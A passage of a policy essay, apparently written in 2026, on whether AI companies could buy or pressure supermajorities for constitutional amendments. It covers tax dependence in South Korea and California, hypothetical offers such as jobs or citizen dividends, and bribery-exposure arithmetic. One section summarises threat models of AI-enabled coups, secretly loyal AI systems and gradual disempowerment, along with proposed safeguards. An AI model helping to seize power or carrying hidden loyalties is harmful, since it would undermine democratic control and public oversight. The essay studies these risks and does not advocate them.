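| South Korea, 2026 | Corporate tax | 136.4 trillion won, 28% of all tax revenue | Official estimate in September |
| South Korea, 2027 | Corporate tax | 216.7 trillion won, against 180 trillion from income tax | Budget forecast |
| California, 2028–29 | Yearly deficit | $15 billion, or $35 billion after a share crash in 2027 | Forecast and crash scenario |
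| United States, third quarter of 2026 | GDP, because of data centres | About 0.3% higher | Simulation using observed spending |
| United States, third quarter of 2026 | GDP, because of data centres and higher share prices | About 0.6% higher | Simulation using observed spending |

Every company pays corporate tax, but Park (2026), in *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*, attributes the forecast rise largely to the two chipmakers. A shutdown like Amalgamated's would be a weak threat, because it would cost the companies about 1.7 trillion won a day in profit. They could more plausibly threaten to build their next factories abroad. An amendment in South Korea needs two-thirds of the National Assembly and then a referendum, so the companies would have to frighten voters as well as legislators.

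The government plans a Future Fund, which would save unexpected revenue in good years for use in bad ones. A reserve like this would weaken a company's threats. In the chamber of 100, a company that could do 22 of harm to each member got its 67 votes for free. If a reserve covered half the harm, members would fear 11 of harm, and the company would get only 56 votes for free. That is enough for a bare majority but 11 short of two-thirds.

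California relies on the stock market more than on any one company. High earners there pay income tax on investment gains and company shares, and income tax receipts have grown at twice their usual rate for three years, according to *The 2027-28 Budget* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). The office, which advises the state legislature, calls the stock market boom an apparent bubble and says that reserves would not cover the deficits after a crash. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) reports that the budget signed in June used revenue from the boom to delay healthcare cuts. No company can credibly threaten to crash the market by itself. But structural power doesn't require a threat, and legislators who have promised to spend the revenue have reason to avoid anything that might frighten investors.

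The US economy relies on AI less than the headlines suggest. Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter and business investment at 12.7%. But Furman assumes that the country imports three-quarters of what goes into the extra data centres, and imports add nothing to GDP. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) likewise finds that AI investment and AI-related imports had roughly equal and opposite effects on growth. In Furman's simulation, if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, with no recession. This is one model, and Furman doesn't present it as definitive. On these figures, an AI company could frighten Seoul much more easily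 than Washington.

### What the offer might be

Most of the offers below are hypothetical. The last column applies the tests of fair payment from the comparison of compensation and bribery.

| Offer in return for an amendment | Who receives it | Would it count as compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, shares or a well-paid job later | The legislator | No, because it depends on the member's vote |
| A data centre, or free AI tutoring and medical advice, for a district | Constituents | Only if the district loses from the amendment and gets the benefit however its member votes |
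| A yearly dividend for every citizen | Everyone | Yes, up to what each person loses |
| Company payments that replace taxes | The treasury, and so taxpayers | Yes, up to the same limit, if the company cannot stop paying at will |

Jobs would probably be a safer way to tempt legislators than cash, because a company doesn't have to promise anything if everybody knows that helpful legislators tend to find work there. Data centres once seemed good for a district, but they may now lose a member votes. Free services would be more popular, and a buyer could use them to make Dal Bó's conditional promise to whole districts.

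Giving every American $1,000 a year would cost about $340 billion, so a trillion-dollar fortune would last about three years. Giving $100 a year to each of Zimbabwe's roughly 16 million people would cost $1.6 billion, or 0.16% of the same fortune. That total is about 250 times the bribes alleged over the 2026 amendment, and $100 is more than a month's income for the majority of Zimbabweans, who live on less than $3 a day. A buyer with such a fortune could therefore publicly offer payments to everyone in a poor country, but could not sustain them for long in a rich one. Such an offer might also win a referendum, which payments to legislators cannot decide.

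Politicians and AI executives are already discussing versions of the dividend, although nobody has tied one to a constitutional change. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take 50% of large AI companies through a national fund, which would pay dividends to citizens and provide money for housing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told Sanders that he supported public ownership but not at 50%, and President Trump spoke of a "partnership with the American public" (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership in AI*). South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has called for a debate on how to share the chipmakers' excess gains (Jung, 2026, *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*).

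The public's bargaining position depends on who owns the shares. Citizens who own them keep receiving the dividend whether or not they please the company. If the dividend is voluntary, the company can stop paying it, and people who had come to depend on the money would have reason to vote as the company wished. If the dividend is offered in exchange for an amendment that removes elections or courts that could enforce the bargain, citizens also give up their only means of making the company keep paying.

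### The argument that AI will concentrate power

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. Governments that live on oil revenue often neglect their citizens because they don't need them to be healthy, educated or content. The paper forecasts that once AI can do most work, companies and governments will earn their money from AI instead of from people and will lose the incentive to look after them. Norway avoided the problem because it had strong institutions before it found oil. If South Korea's corporate tax revenue does overtake its income tax revenue in 2027, that would be the beginning of the shift the paper forecasts. But income tax revenue there is also growing, by an estimated 17% in 2026, partly because the chipmakers are paying large bonuses, so the state is so far gaining from the boom through workers as well as companies.

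Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose control to AI without anyone planning a takeover. Economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces them, companies and governments that rely on AI outcompete the rest. Economic power then turns into influence over the law, which leads to more reliance on AI. On this account, a constitution might change through a series of amendments that each looked good for growth. A legislator who sincerely supported an amendment would have a reservation price of zero, and a higher voting threshold would not raise the price of that vote.

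*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how people could seize power without a legislature. A coup has always needed many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials might obey one leader, be secretly loyal to the people who built them, or give a small group abilities that nobody else has. A leader who took power this way might still want a two-thirds vote to look legitimate, but could get it through fear. The paper proposes that developers forbid their systems from helping with coups, that auditors look for secret loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the strongest systems.

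Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for the whole population, and that its bargain with citizens may fail if that need disappears. He also thinks that data centres' share of US growth already ties the government's interests to those of the technology companies. He favours higher taxes on the rich, and tells other billionaires that if they do not support a good version of these taxes they will get a bad one. He heads an AI company that funds one side of the fight over regulation, so he has interests on both sides of this argument.

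### Reasons to doubt it

All four are forecasts that assume AI much more capable or more widely used than it was when they were written. Evidence from 2026 gives some support to people who doubt them, since two factions of the AI industry funded opposite sides of the same election. Such competition protects a constitution only while no company pulls far ahead, because the leader's growth both raises the buyer's budget and shrinks W.

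Public hostility raises the voting cost, and the ballot measures suggest that this hostility is strong. It would matter most for an amendment that voters connected with an AI company. A president using a company's money to seek a longer term would try to hide the connection, so the hostility would help block the amendment only if somebody revealed it.

Because bribery is a crime, the buyer's risk of exposure grows with the number of sellers. At the earlier rate of a 5% chance per seller, the risk is 68% with 22 sellers and over 99% with all 100. To avoid being outbid by a rich rival, a buyer has to pay far more members than she needs, which raises that risk. The rival could also pay for evidence, which would require only one member to confess, while outbidding her would take 34 members. But bribery law does not cover dividends or a threat to build elsewhere, and it offers no protection where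 the prosecutors answer to the buyer.

Taxes would do little to make a supermajority unaffordable for a very rich buyer. If a tax took half of a trillion-dollar fortune, the $294 million price of two-thirds of the chamber would rise from 0.03% of the fortune to 0.06%. Taxation helps more by entitling the state to what a company could otherwise offer as a favour. The drawback is that a government that raises more from AI companies has more to lose if they leave. Voter support for taxing the rich is mixed. In November Californians made a higher income tax on top earners permanent, but a proposed wealth tax was trailing the morning after the election.

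Some legislators will not sell their votes at any price. In the chamber with 55 opponents, a two-thirds rule stops even the richest buyer if 34 of them, or 62%, refuse money, whereas a bare majority rule would require 50 of the 55 to refuse. When a buyer's budget has no practical limit, the threshold matters only because it sets how many such legislators are needed to block the buyer.
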